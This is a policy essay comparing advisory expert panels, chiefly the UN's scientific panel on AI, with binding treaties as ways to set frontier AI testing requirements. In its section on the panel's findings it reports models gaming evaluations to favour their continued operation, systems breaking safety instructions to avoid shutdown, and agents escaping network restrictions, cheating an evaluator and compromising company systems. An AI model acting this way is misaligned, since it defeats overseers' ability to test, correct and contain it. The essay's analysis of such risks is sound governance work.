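# Advisory expert panels and negotiated binding agreements as ways to set frontier AI safety requirements

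## What advisory panels and binding agreements decide about frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A safety requirement is a rule that a government imposes on the developers of these models, such as a duty to test a model before release, report incidents, or keep a dangerous capability below some limit. Any government can write such a rule alone, but a model built in one country can be used, misused, or cause accidents in many others. For this reason, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, warn that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even within a single state. They add that the geopolitical rewards of fast AI development may discourage governments from regulating adequately.

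An advisory panel is a body of independent experts that reports or recommends but cannot oblige a government to act. A binding agreement is a text that governments negotiate and that creates legal obligations for every government that joins it. A state usually takes on the full obligations when it ratifies the agreement, or formally consents to be bound, rather than when it signs. Both differ from a voluntary pledge, which is a public commitment by governments or companies that creates no legal obligation, such as a company's promise to follow the code of conduct for advanced AI that came out of the G7's Hiroshima process in 2023.

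### Who decides whether a model gets an independent test

One question is whether a government must require independent testing before a developer releases a frontier model, meaning that somebody other than the developer runs the tests or at least checks them. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of recent treaty proposals, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) explain why many researchers want independent testing. Developers know their models best, but they have a conflict of interest when they design tests that could reveal risks in their products.

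An advisory panel leaves the decision to the government. The panel may find that developers' own tests are unreliable, or explicitly recommend outside testing, and the government may then pass a law, pass a weaker one, or do nothing. The government need not explain its decision unless a separate law requires it to respond. Some panels are not allowed to make recommendations. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of its new 40-member scientific panel on AI call for one annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Members could describe what happens when developers test poorly, but they would overstep their terms if they told governments to require better testing.

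Governments negotiate the terms of a binding agreement together, and each chooses whether to join. A government that joins must require the testing the agreement describes. Later governments must do the same for as long as the country remains a party, even if they campaigned against the agreement.

A binding agreement on AI may require rather little. The first such treaty, and the only one that exists, is the framework convention that the Council of Europe (2024), a European human-rights organisation, opened for signature in Vilnius. It obliges parties to adopt measures that require testing before first use, and again after significant modification, "where appropriate". The testing clause does not specify who should do the testing, so parties probably do not have to require independent tests. A government could plausibly claim to comply if it considered developers' own tests good enough,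 or if it thought testing inappropriate for some class of model.

### Five jobs inside one requirement

Requiring independent testing involves five tasks: finding the facts, judging how much risk is acceptable, writing the rule, enforcing it, and revising it as models change. A panel or a treaty can take over some of these tasks and leave the rest with whoever already does them.

Specialists have an obvious advantage over ministers in establishing what a model can do and whether a test would detect it. Scholefield and colleagues call model evaluation an immature science. Rewording a prompt can shift a model's score significantly, and nobody can list in advance every capability that might cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe.

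Expert panels have a weaker claim to judge how much risk to accept, as a dispute recounted by Scholefield and colleagues shows. Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be harmless, because answering biology questions is much easier than helping a novice build a weapon. He assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, so he wants more persuasive tests, such as a randomised trial with non-experts. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil think developers should have to provide positive evidence of safety, as firms in other high-risk industries do. An ambiguous test result would therefore permit release under Righetti's assumption but not under Miotti and Wasil's standard. More testing would not necessarily settle the dispute, since part of it is about who should bear the consequences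 of uncertainty.

Writing the rule involves choices that look technical but have large consequences. One is which models to cover. Most treaty proposals use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Among the proposals for international agreements, the strictest threshold is Miotti and Wasil's 10<sup>21</sup>, which is ten thousand times lower than the loosest, the 10<sup>25</sup> suggested by the campaign group PauseAI. The rule's drafters must also decide who tests the models and how much access the testers get. Merlin Stein and others would have private auditors run standardised, lower-risk tests with the same access as any customer. Public bodies with security clearance would test for critical risks, with access to the model's inner workings.

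Enforcement requires someone who can check compliance and stop a release. Marta Ziosi and others expect that a national AI safety institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own jurisdiction, in which case the other governments in a treaty would have to accept its results on trust or under a system of mutual recognition.

Compute thresholds need revision because they become outdated. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls roughly tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model just above the threshold today could have an equally capable successor well below it in two years, and an unrevised rule would not require testing the successor.

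Ho and colleagues divide the work along similar lines. A Commission on Frontier AI, comparable to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, would build expert consensus on risks. A separate governance organisation, comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set standards, help implement them and possibly monitor compliance. Ho and colleagues do not list judging how much risk to accept as a separate function. They probably should, because that is where a scientific finding becomes a political choice, and the two designs treat it very differently.

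| Stage | Under an advisory panel | Under a binding agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the facts | The panel publishes an account; the government may commission its own | Each government does this itself, unless the text creates a scientific body |
| Judging acceptable risk | The government decides; the panel may offer a view | The parties decide jointly, as far as the text is specific |
| Writing the rule | The government decides | The text sets common terms and national law fills in the rest |
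| Enforcing it on developers | The government decides | Usually each government; the text may give powers to an international body |
| Revising it | The government decides, at any time | The parties change the common terms together; each may change the national rules that go beyond them |

An advisory panel leaves a government's powers intact, but the government is no longer the only official voice on the facts. Some governments object even to that. The Inquirer reported that when the UN chose its panel, an American official, Lovelace, said "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. Because the panel only advises, the objection is easier to understand as a worry about who gets to describe the risks. Lovelace also complained that the selection of members had lacked transparency, which fits that reading.

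The binding agreements in the right-hand column cover a much wider range. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would set a compute threshold and, for models above it, require audits of the models and of the companies' information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A government that joined would give up sole control over most of the decisions in the table. The Council of Europe's convention instead leaves enforcement to each party, which must set up or designate its own independent mechanism, with adequate powers, to oversee compliance.

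### Obligation, precision and delegation

A vocabulary from international relations makes these differences easier to state. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, broke down what makes an international arrangement law-like into three properties. (One of the five, Duncan Snidal, later worked on the paper by Ho and colleagues as well.)

*Obligation* is how far a commitment legally binds those who make it. A state may not drop a legal obligation just because its preferences have changed, and if it breaks the commitment, injured states can make legal claims against it. *Precision* is how clearly a rule specifies the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. *Delegation* is how much authority the parties have given outsiders, such as courts, arbitrators or international organisations, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and possibly make further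 rules.

Obligation, precision and delegation are matters of degree, and each can vary independently. The Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer had high obligation but low precision and low delegation. The Montreal Protocol, two years later, added precise rules but still delegated little. American antitrust law combines vague wording with strong delegation, and it works because courts have spent decades deciding what the wording means. Abbott and colleagues note that most areas of international relations have no such courts in regular use, so the states that a vague norm is supposed to govern usually interpret it themselves. The phrase "where appropriate" in an AI treaty would have a looser meaning if each government applied it to itself than if a tribunal applied it to particular releases.

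The UN's scientific panel sits near the bottom of this scale. The resolution that created it imposes duties on panel members, such as disclosing conflicts of interest, but no safety duty on governments. It precisely specifies the panel's size, terms of office and calendar, and contains no provisions on regulating developers. The General Assembly has delegated to the panel the task of synthesising existing research outside the military domain, without any power to make or apply rules.

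The Council of Europe's convention ranks higher on obligation. Most of its articles begin "Each Party shall", and states join it by ratification or an equivalent formal act. According to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), however, it had not entered into force by September 2026. Escape clauses also weaken the obligation, since a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests. Precision is low. The article on reliability, for example, requires measures only "as appropriate" to promote the reliability of AI systems and trust in their outputs. Delegation is low too, since a conference of the parties may recommend interpretations and help to settle disputes amicably but cannot rule on them. The 1985 ozone convention has a similar profile.

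Adding up the three properties into a single score would be a mistake. *The Concept of International Delegation* notes that high precision may go with low delegation, because a text that spells everything out leaves an outside body little to decide. Abbott and colleagues recall that at the 1998 conference on the International Criminal Court, the United States pressed for clear and specific definitions of each offence to avoid giving the court broad authority. A frontier AI treaty would face the same trade-off. Fixing a compute threshold and a list of tests would give the institute running the tests a narrow job, while requiring "adequate" testing and letting the institute decide what was adequate would give it a great deal of authority.

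### A binding rule can be a weak one

None of the three properties measures how much a rule demands. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left strictness out of their definition, and noted that a declaration with no legal force could have the same content as a treaty. A more precise rule is not necessarily stricter. In their example, a driver who normally does 50 miles per hour may slow to 40 when a sign reads "drive slowly", but a limit of 55 would not slow her down.

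The Council of Europe's convention binds governments to very little on frontier AI. Private companies build most frontier models, and unless they are acting on a public authority's behalf, each party can choose between applying the convention's principles and obligations to them and taking "other appropriate measures". It may change that choice at any time. The convention generally excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use. On moratoriums and bans, it requires each party only to assess whether certain uses need one. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions, including the one for most private-sector activity, to limit the treaty's effectiveness. Its drafters, however, were writing a human-rights treaty, and according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), it does not expressly regulate the economic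 and market aspects of AI.

An advisory panel with the right mandate could recommend a far stricter rule than any in the convention. For example, it could recommend that no developer release a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP until a public institute has examined the model's inner workings and given permission. A government could reject this recommendation immediately.

A binding agreement can set a minimum or a maximum for what governments require. The convention sets a minimum, since any party may grant wider protection than the text requires, so it restricts only governments that want to do less. Negotiators could instead write an agreement that sets a maximum, for instance to spare developers from having to pass different tests in each country, but this would stop a cautious government from requiring more. An advisory panel's findings may bring political pressure, but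 they don't set a legal minimum or maximum.

There are four broad positions on how governments should use expert panels and binding agreements. Some people want only expert advice, which each government would be free to reject. Others want an agreement that binds every government that joins. A third group wants to combine the two, so that a panel's findings feed into legal duties. A fourth wants neither and would rely on national rules and voluntary pledges.

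## Advisory panels: how their advice constrains a government, and the case for them

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the clearest current example of an expert panel whose advice is not binding. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 without a vote, so no government had to go on record for or against it. Its effect on safety requirements depends on what its members find, who hears about their findings, and how awkward those findings make it for a government to do nothing.

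### How the UN Scientific Panel works

The UN General Assembly set three-year terms for the panel's members and allowed them to supplement their annual report with shorter briefs on topics they choose. They present the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments and other interested groups. The panel's co-chairs also appear before the General Assembly up to twice a year to hear governments' views.

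The Secretary-General publishes an open call with criteria for members and draws up a list of 40 names, giving "due consideration" to governments' nominees. The General Assembly then appoints the members. UN employees are ineligible, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The United States, China and Germany each have two members on the current panel, and 34 other countries have one each. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, co-chair it because the resolution calls for one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

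Governments disagreed about how close they should be to the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted more say in nominating experts and a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration. Global North countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted what Oweke calls a vague resolution out of political expediency.

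That resolution does not specify how the panel should set its rules of procedure. The UN's climate and biodiversity panels each have a plenary, a body of all member governments, which decides how experts handle conflicts of interest, prepare reports and make decisions. The UN Scientific Panel has no plenary, and the resolution does not specify who reviews a draft or how members settle disagreements. The members seem to have worked out some of this themselves. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), Ressa told reporters that a finding needed broad scientific consensus before it could go into the first report.

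Governments were also wary of UN staff. Oweke says they wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical support, and were unwilling to leave the secretariat to its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office coordinates the secretariat anyway. As a safeguard, the people who help with drafting and editing come from the UN University and answer to the panel on matters of substance.

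### What the panel has found so far

In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) said that developers largely design the safety tests for their own frontier models, and that government experts mostly see the test data developers choose to share. Without the kind of independent testing to a common standard that the pharmaceutical and aviation industries have, "assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill". Some developers have begun to restrict models that exceed a risk threshold, but they define the thresholds themselves and nobody outside the company verifies them.

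The tests are also becoming less trustworthy. Leading models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested, and can produce misleading results that favour their continued operation. In laboratory settings, AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. The panel concluded that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence to make good decisions but may be too late to act by the time they have it.

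The panel did not recommend any requirements based on any of this. At the launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the panel's role, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations.

The report's wording suggests what many on the panel would like. It says that national and regional AI safety institutes "may help" to build capacity, and it calls structured dialogue between developers, governments and scientists "critical". It also says that a balanced approach to governance would combine binding legislation with softer tools such as technical standards. But it doesn't tell a minister which models to test, who should test them, or what result should block a release. The panel concedes that there is little evidence on how well governance instruments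 work, so it might have struggled to recommend a detailed rule even if its terms had allowed one.

The first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in September 2026, dealt with a single incident. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions, communicated between runs meant to be separate, and cheated an evaluator. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The panel's summary of the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, calls the episode one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one route to loss of control. The panel uses that term to mean that people can no longer count on being able to steer, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts on its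 own.

The panel members' default reading of the incident is that people neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are advancing more slowly than capabilities. They also raised a more serious possibility, that current training methods lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. If so, safeguards designed today might fail once agents can understand them and plan around them. The brief does not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen.

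Again the panel made no recommendations. It reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers. It also observed that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. This is a good argument for making developers report incidents to a shared body, though the panel did not ask governments to require it. The nearest thing to a demand came from one member, Qinghua Lu, who said in the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones", but did not specify who "we" referred to.

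### The safety report and the climate panel

Governments already had one international review of this science, now called the International AI Safety Report. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio says he became its chair in November 2023, after 30 countries and representatives of the EU and the UN agreed on it at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Its remit is narrower than the UN panel's, covering the safety of current and anticipated general-purpose AI but not AI's effects on farming, schools or minority languages. It also began with closer ties to one government, Britain's. The Independent, in *AI experts ‘uncertain’ on technology’s future, report says*, quoted Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, as saying she had commissioned it.

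Like the UN panel, the safety report summarises evidence and leaves the rules to governments. Bengio leads both, and the UN panel adopted the phrase "evidence dilemma" after the safety report had used it. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments a much larger role. They agree on the outline of each report and nominate authors. Scientists write the chapters, and outside experts and governments comment on drafts. Government delegates then meet to approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus, with authors present to check that each sentence still matches the chapters. Delegates accept the chapters as a whole, without rewriting them. Oweke notes that a full cycle takes six to seven years and that approval has become harder as climate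 change has become more politicised.

In return, governments get ownership of the findings. A government whose delegates approved a sentence on the causes of warming cannot easily dismiss it later as the opinion of foreign academics. The UN Scientific Panel's preliminary report instead carries a disclaimer that nothing in it represents the official views of any government, so a government that dislikes a finding may treat it as the view of 40 individuals.

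Bengio told reporters that people with experience of the political wrangling over IPCC summaries had advised the panel to keep science and policy separate. Doing so removes political pressure to weaken the findings, but the need for consensus among scientists is also likely to make them cautious. Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 scientists from different contexts had to agree, and the most contested findings took the most evidence and negotiation.

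### How much legal force advice can have

If a panel that was allowed to make recommendations called for outside tests before the release of any frontier model, how hard it would be for a government to refuse would depend on the recommendation's legal effect.

If a panel only publishes its advice, a government can refuse it by saying nothing, and risks only the embarrassment its critics can create. The UN Scientific Panel is in this position, or perhaps a slightly weaker one, because a finding that developers' tests are unreliable includes no proposal that a minister could be seen to reject.

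A government with a duty to reply to a panel's advice cannot stay silent. Under the UK's Climate Change Act 2008, for example, ministers must respond each year to the points in a progress report by the independent Climate Change Committee. Under a similar duty for AI, a government that refused outside testing would have to take a public position by a fixed date, and someone would have to sign it. But the position could be bland, such as a promise to keep testing arrangements under review. A court could order the government to reply, but would have little basis for objecting to a bland reply.

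The stronger version is "comply or explain", where a government must follow the advice or publish its reasons for not doing so. Under the same British law, ministers must publish their reasons if they set a carbon budget, a five-year cap on national emissions, at a different level from the one the Committee recommended. Having to give reasons constrains a government more than having to reply, because other people can check the reasons. A government that rejected advice to require outside testing might argue that developers' own tests are good enough, or that outside testers would leak trade secrets. If a model that had passed its developer's tests then caused a serious accident, the government's explanation would be on record. In countries where judges review official decisions, they might also reject an irrational explanation without choosing a policy themselves.

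Under a comply-or-explain rule, a government can still easily refuse a panel's advice. It need only say that it would rather have frontier models sooner and accept the extra risk, and no expert can show that this preference is mistaken. But the rule would force the government to admit to voters that it had made that choice.

Finally, a law can provide that advice takes effect unless the government or legislature rejects it by a deadline. The United States adopted a version of this in 1990 for closing military bases. Once the President had approved an independent commission's list, the closures went ahead unless Congress voted down the entire list within 45 days. Rejecting advice under such a law requires a majority, time on the agenda, and a willingness to overrule the experts openly. If a divided legislature does nothing, the testing rule takes effect, which would not happen under a mere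 duty to reply or to explain.

For AI, that would be a very large change, because divided legislatures find it easiest to do nothing. It also stretches the idea of advice, since a panel whose text becomes a rule by default has something close to rule-making power, and the government keeps only a veto. People who worry about unelected experts would have much stronger grounds to object to such a panel than to the UN panel.

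The UN panel could not move far in this direction under its present terms, because its reports must be "non-prescriptive". A national law could still require ministers to respond to the panel's findings. For example, they might have to say whether they accept that safety now depends on developers' goodwill and, if not, explain why. The EU has gone further by linking its own scientific panel to the regulator that enforces its AI Act.

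### Pressure without a legal duty

Any government is legally free to disregard the preliminary report, although Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, claimed in a United Nations press release that the realities it described were now "impossible to set aside". Whether a government can comfortably disregard the report depends on whether other people use it.

Journalists have already reported the panel's descriptions as demands. Global Issues, in *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), carried a UN News story that began with the panel calling for safeguards "to be adapted". The Hindustan Times reported in *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* that the UN had called for "a comprehensive review of the technology". Even the UN's own explainer, UNRIC's *AI explained*, presents the need for common standards and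 stronger independent evaluation as a finding. This gives the panel some of the publicity of a recommendation, while its members can truthfully say they made none. But governments that read the headlines may come to doubt that the panel is neutral.

Asked what would happen if governments and companies ignored the panel, Ressa said that journalists would have to bring the facts to the public. She was speaking for herself rather than as co-chair.

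A panel's finding gives opposition legislators a text that neither they nor the government wrote. A committee can ask a minister which parts of it he disputes and, if he disputes none, what he intends to do.

Courts could use the findings too, because a government or company that ignores a documented danger will find it harder to claim later that nobody could have foreseen it. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made a political version of this point at the report's launch when he said, "We can no longer say we did not know," as UN News (2026) reported. In the Urgenda climate case of 2019, the Dutch Supreme Court drew on IPCC findings about the cuts that developed countries needed to make when it upheld an order that the state cut emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020.

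A similar ruling on AI looks much less likely now. The Dutch court could rely on figures for emission cuts that governments had repeatedly endorsed at climate negotiations, and on human-rights obligations that already bound the state. The UN Scientific Panel has published no comparable figure for AI safety, and governments do not approve its text. A judge might reasonably use the preliminary report as evidence of what ministers could have known in July 2026, but would struggle to derive a specific testing rule from it.

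Pressure can also come from other governments. The panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Its report gives these countries an account of the risks that doesn't come from an American or Chinese company, and they can cite it when they ask more of the countries where those companies are based. They can do so through a formal procedure, since the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue must hold consultations among governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. According to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, that Dialogue will take place in May 2027, and the panel's next annual report will inform it. Any common understandings would not be binding, but governments would have agreed on their wording.

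Through these channels, pure advice has the most effect on governments that are already open to criticism. A government that controls its newspapers, courts and legislature has little to fear at home from an unwelcome finding, and faces criticism mainly from other governments.

### How governments escape

A government that dislikes a panel's advice can ignore it, or act earlier, for example by influencing who sits on the panel. For the UN's panel, governments may nominate candidates, and together they decide whether to appoint the people on the Secretary-General's list. The open call and the limits on nationality and affiliation make it hard for any one government to pack the panel, but a government may still be able to keep a particular critic off it.

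Governments can also narrow the questions that experts may ask, as they did over a few weeks in 2025 while drafting the UN resolution. The second draft mentioned the "non-military domain" only when describing the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that had promised the panel. The third draft added that the resolution itself did not cover military AI. The fourth, in July, extended the limit to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue, and the final resolution kept it.

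Because of this exclusion, the panel's preliminary report left out military applications, autonomous weapons, and malicious uses of chemical and biological technology where they concern the military domain. This leaves a gap, because a government may resist strict limits on a frontier model because its armed forces want to use it, and the panel may not examine that motive or the risks that come with it.

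Governments can edit the IPCC's text to avoid being constrained by its advice, but they mostly can't do this with the UN Scientific Panel. They have no right to approve the Panel's text, and each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government.

The panel's funding is more vulnerable, since a government can weaken the panel by withholding money, without attacking it. The Secretary-General must support the panel from existing UN resources, and the resolution only encourages states, companies and foundations to contribute more, provided the contributions are public. The donors to the preliminary report were Germany, Japan, Spain and a private body, the Omidyar Network Fund. At its launch, Guterres complained that member states do not always pay even their compulsory UN contributions in full and on time.

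Governments can also end the panel. The resolution allows the General Assembly to decide whether to continue it when the Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The panel's members began their first three-year terms in February 2026, so the decision could come before those terms end. Members who want the panel to continue have some reason to avoid offending a majority of states before the decision.

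### The case for stopping at advice

The best arguments for relying on advice alone come from people who lead or defend the UN panel, though not all of them want governments to stop at advice. Guterres, for example, wants shared rules, and he told governments at the launch, "do not wait". Still, someone who opposed binding rules would need the same reasons these people give for keeping the panel purely advisory.

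One reason for advisory panels is that governments have to agree on the facts before they can agree on rules. "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand," Guterres said in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. Governments that disagree about whether a test can detect a dangerous capability will have trouble agreeing on when to require it, and writing a rule too soon may lock in a bad one. Ressa's account of the panel's work offers some encouragement. She said scientists from every region looked at the same evidence and reached the same conclusions. She thinks the report is usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it does not prescribe policy.

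The panel's own evidence dilemma counts against this argument. If good evidence tends to arrive after the time to act, waiting for agreed facts means regulating late. Ressa acknowledged the problem, telling reporters that policy fails both when it waits for evidence and when it acts without it. A defender of pure advice could answer that experts can agree quickly on what they don't know. Bengio made a similar point when he urged decision-makers to choose policies that would hold up whether AI progress stalls next month or speeds up because AI systems increasingly do AI research. That is a strong reason to set up a panel early, but it gives little reason to postpone rules until the panel has finished, since uncertainty about a danger can justify a precaution as well as a delay.

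A second argument is that experts speak more freely when their advice has no automatic consequences. Bengio said that recommending policies would make the panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to provide evidence. If a finding that a model could help build a weapon immediately blocked the model's release, the developer would have millions of dollars at stake in the wording and would lobby over it.

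The IPCC is a partial counterexample, however. Its summaries aren't binding, but governments fight over the wording because they expect it to matter later in negotiations, elections and courtrooms. Lack of legal force evidently doesn't keep politics out when the stakes are high enough. Keeping governments out of the drafting probably protects the UN's AI panel more than its lack of binding power does. In principle, a panel whose findings carried legal weight could have the same protection.

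The argument about values seems to me the strongest, and it does not depend on optimism about experts. Bengio distinguished truth from preferences and said that truth gets distorted when the two mix. Scientists can estimate how likely a test is to miss a dangerous capability, but more research on the test will not settle whether a country should accept that likelihood in exchange for earlier access to a useful medicine or a stronger economy. Voters can remove a government that decides this badly, but they cannot remove a member of the UN Scientific Panel. This supports leaving the final decision with governments, though it does not show that each of them must decide separately.

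A reporter from the AFP news agency objected to Bengio and Ressa that the IPCC had spent decades explaining the science of climate change and "it didn't work". Bengio replied that the UN had created the Global Dialogue to seek agreement on policy, and that scientists, including himself and Ressa, argue for policies elsewhere in their own names. This is a fair defence of separating scientific advice from policymaking, but the Dialogue is a limited means of reaching agreement. It meets for at most two days a year, and its regular product is a summary by its co-chairs.

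### Politics and company employees on the panel

Critics can also argue that experts are less apolitical than the case for advice assumes. Governments' nominations and regional balance affect who joins the panel, and members must choose what to study and which gaps to call urgent. At the briefing, Ressa said that the report's strongest directional claim was that governance should shift from moderating individual pieces of content to the design of the systems that spread them. Many people would call that a policy recommendation, even if the panel would not.

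The usual reply is that political leanings tend to cancel out in a mixed group. The UN panel has members from the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel, and it would be surprising if they all shared a bias towards strict AI regulation. I find this reply more convincing about what the report includes than about what it omits. A scientist whose government punishes dissent can tell which findings would cause trouble without formal instructions, and requiring broad consensus makes it easier to drop an uncomfortable finding than to insert a false one.

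Ties to AI firms are a more specific worry. Oweke counts four members who hold primary positions at large American technology companies, and notes that some of these companies have been accused of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research. The resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when they are nominated, and to keep doing so after appointment. It does not require the disclosures to be published, or members with conflicts to step aside.

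Banning company employees would exclude much of the practical knowledge of how to build and test AI models, since by the panel's count 91% of notable models in 2025 came from the private sector. It would also leave a good deal of corporate influence in place, because industry heavily funds AI research, as Oweke points out. Four people out of 40 cannot easily block a text that needs broad rather than unanimous agreement, and the limit on shared affiliations keeps any single company to two seats at most.

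The panel's published work does not look like that of a captured body. Its members wrote that safety depends on developers' goodwill, that developers' ability to prevent misuse of their proprietary models is "currently insufficient", and that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. Company employees may still have softened other passages, and readers cannot tell from the finished text. Publishing the disclosures and having members leave the room when the panel drafts passages about their employers would address much of this worry while keeping their expertise. The panel could probably adopt both rules itself, since governments never settled its rules.

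## Binding agreements: how they constrain a government, and the case for them

A government can ignore the UN Scientific Panel without breaking any law. But if it joins a treaty requiring independent testing and then allows the release of an untested model, it breaks a promise to other states, which can demand that it comply. A proposal must go through many steps to become such an obligation, though, and a government can weaken or escape the obligation at almost every step.

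### How an agreement comes to bind

Governments first have to agree to negotiate, and they may do so without agreeing that the result should be binding. In November 2026, more than 120 countries met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), nearly 100 of them pushed for quick adoption of binding rules. The United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, and the forum needs every member to agree. The countries gave themselves two more years to draft proposals, which may be optional. On AI more broadly, the UN General Assembly plans an informal meeting on 15 December 2026. Its purpose, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, is to build political support before the Global Dialogue in May 2027. That is a more limited aim than negotiating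 a treaty.

Once negotiations begin, a government can protect its freedom through the wording of the agreement. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by someone who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government, criticizes such wording in the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The accord says the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt certain controls and audits. A government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could show that a company had failed to comply. Treaty drafters face the same choice. If a treaty says that a party "shall consider requiring" independent tests, rather than "shall require" them, the party only has to consider it.

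The negotiators then adopt a text by consensus, which gives every state a veto, or by vote. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, the default at an international conference is a two-thirds majority, though states often choose consensus instead. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and within a week the UN General Assembly had adopted the same text by 154 votes to three. But adoption only settles the wording, and a majority cannot make an outvoted state join. Voting tends to produce a stronger text with fewer parties. For AI, the stronger text would not make up for the missing parties if they were the states with frontier developers.

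Signing comes next, and it commits a state to little. Until a signatory makes clear that it will not join, it must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, never ratified it, and told the UN in 2019 that it did not intend to. A country that signed a testing treaty could probably let its developers go on releasing untested models while it decided whether to ratify.

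Ratification often needs the legislature's consent. Two-thirds of the US Senate must approve a formal treaty, so a president could sign one in good faith and fail to get it ratified. Unless the treaty forbids them or they would undermine its purpose, a state may also attach reservations when it ratifies. These exclude or change particular provisions for that state alone. For example, a state might accept independent testing for all models except those built for its armed forces. Negotiators often write this exception into the treaty as a national security exemption. Every party can then use it, and each will usually claim the right to judge what its own security requires.

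A treaty doesn't bind even the states that have ratified it until it enters into force. Most treaties require a certain number of ratifications first, and some require ratification by particular states. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 lists 44 states that must all ratify, and it still isn't in force because several have not. An AI treaty could require ratification by both the United States and China. Neither country would then have to restrain its developers while the other's developers remained unbound, but either could stop the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it.

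A treaty binds states, so a developer usually has no new duty until national law creates one. In the UK, this takes an Act of Parliament. Courts in some other countries can apply a treaty provision directly if it is precise enough, but a clause about "appropriate" testing probably would not be. The government generally chooses the regulator, penalties and procedure, but it cannot use a gap in its own law to excuse a breach of the treaty.

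Governments mostly report on their own compliance. If another party disputes a report, the two usually have to negotiate, since an international court can hear the case only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. A government can also normally withdraw. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on nuclear weapons lets a party leave on three months' notice if it states which "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A testing treaty with a similar clause would resemble a strict form of "comply or explain". A new government could drop the testing requirement within months, but it would have to publicly give its reasons to other governments as well as to voters, and accept that those governments might drop their own requirements.

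### Floors and ceilings

A floor in a treaty is the least strict a government's rules may be, and a ceiling is the most strict they may be. The EU's AI Act is largely a ceiling within its scope, because member states may not add their own restrictions unless the act permits them.

A binding agreement can set a minimum standard for governments by limiting what developers may do. For instance, an agreement to ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP limits how much compute developers may use in a training run. The ban is a minimum standard because any government could still choose a lower limit.

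World trade rules on food safety fall between the two. A country may set a stricter standard than the international one if it has a scientific justification, and the EU lost a case in 1998 because its ban on hormone-treated beef did not rest on an adequate risk assessment. A similar rule for frontier AI would probably work as a ceiling in practice, because the science of testing models is so immature that a cautious government would struggle to prove that its extra test was necessary.

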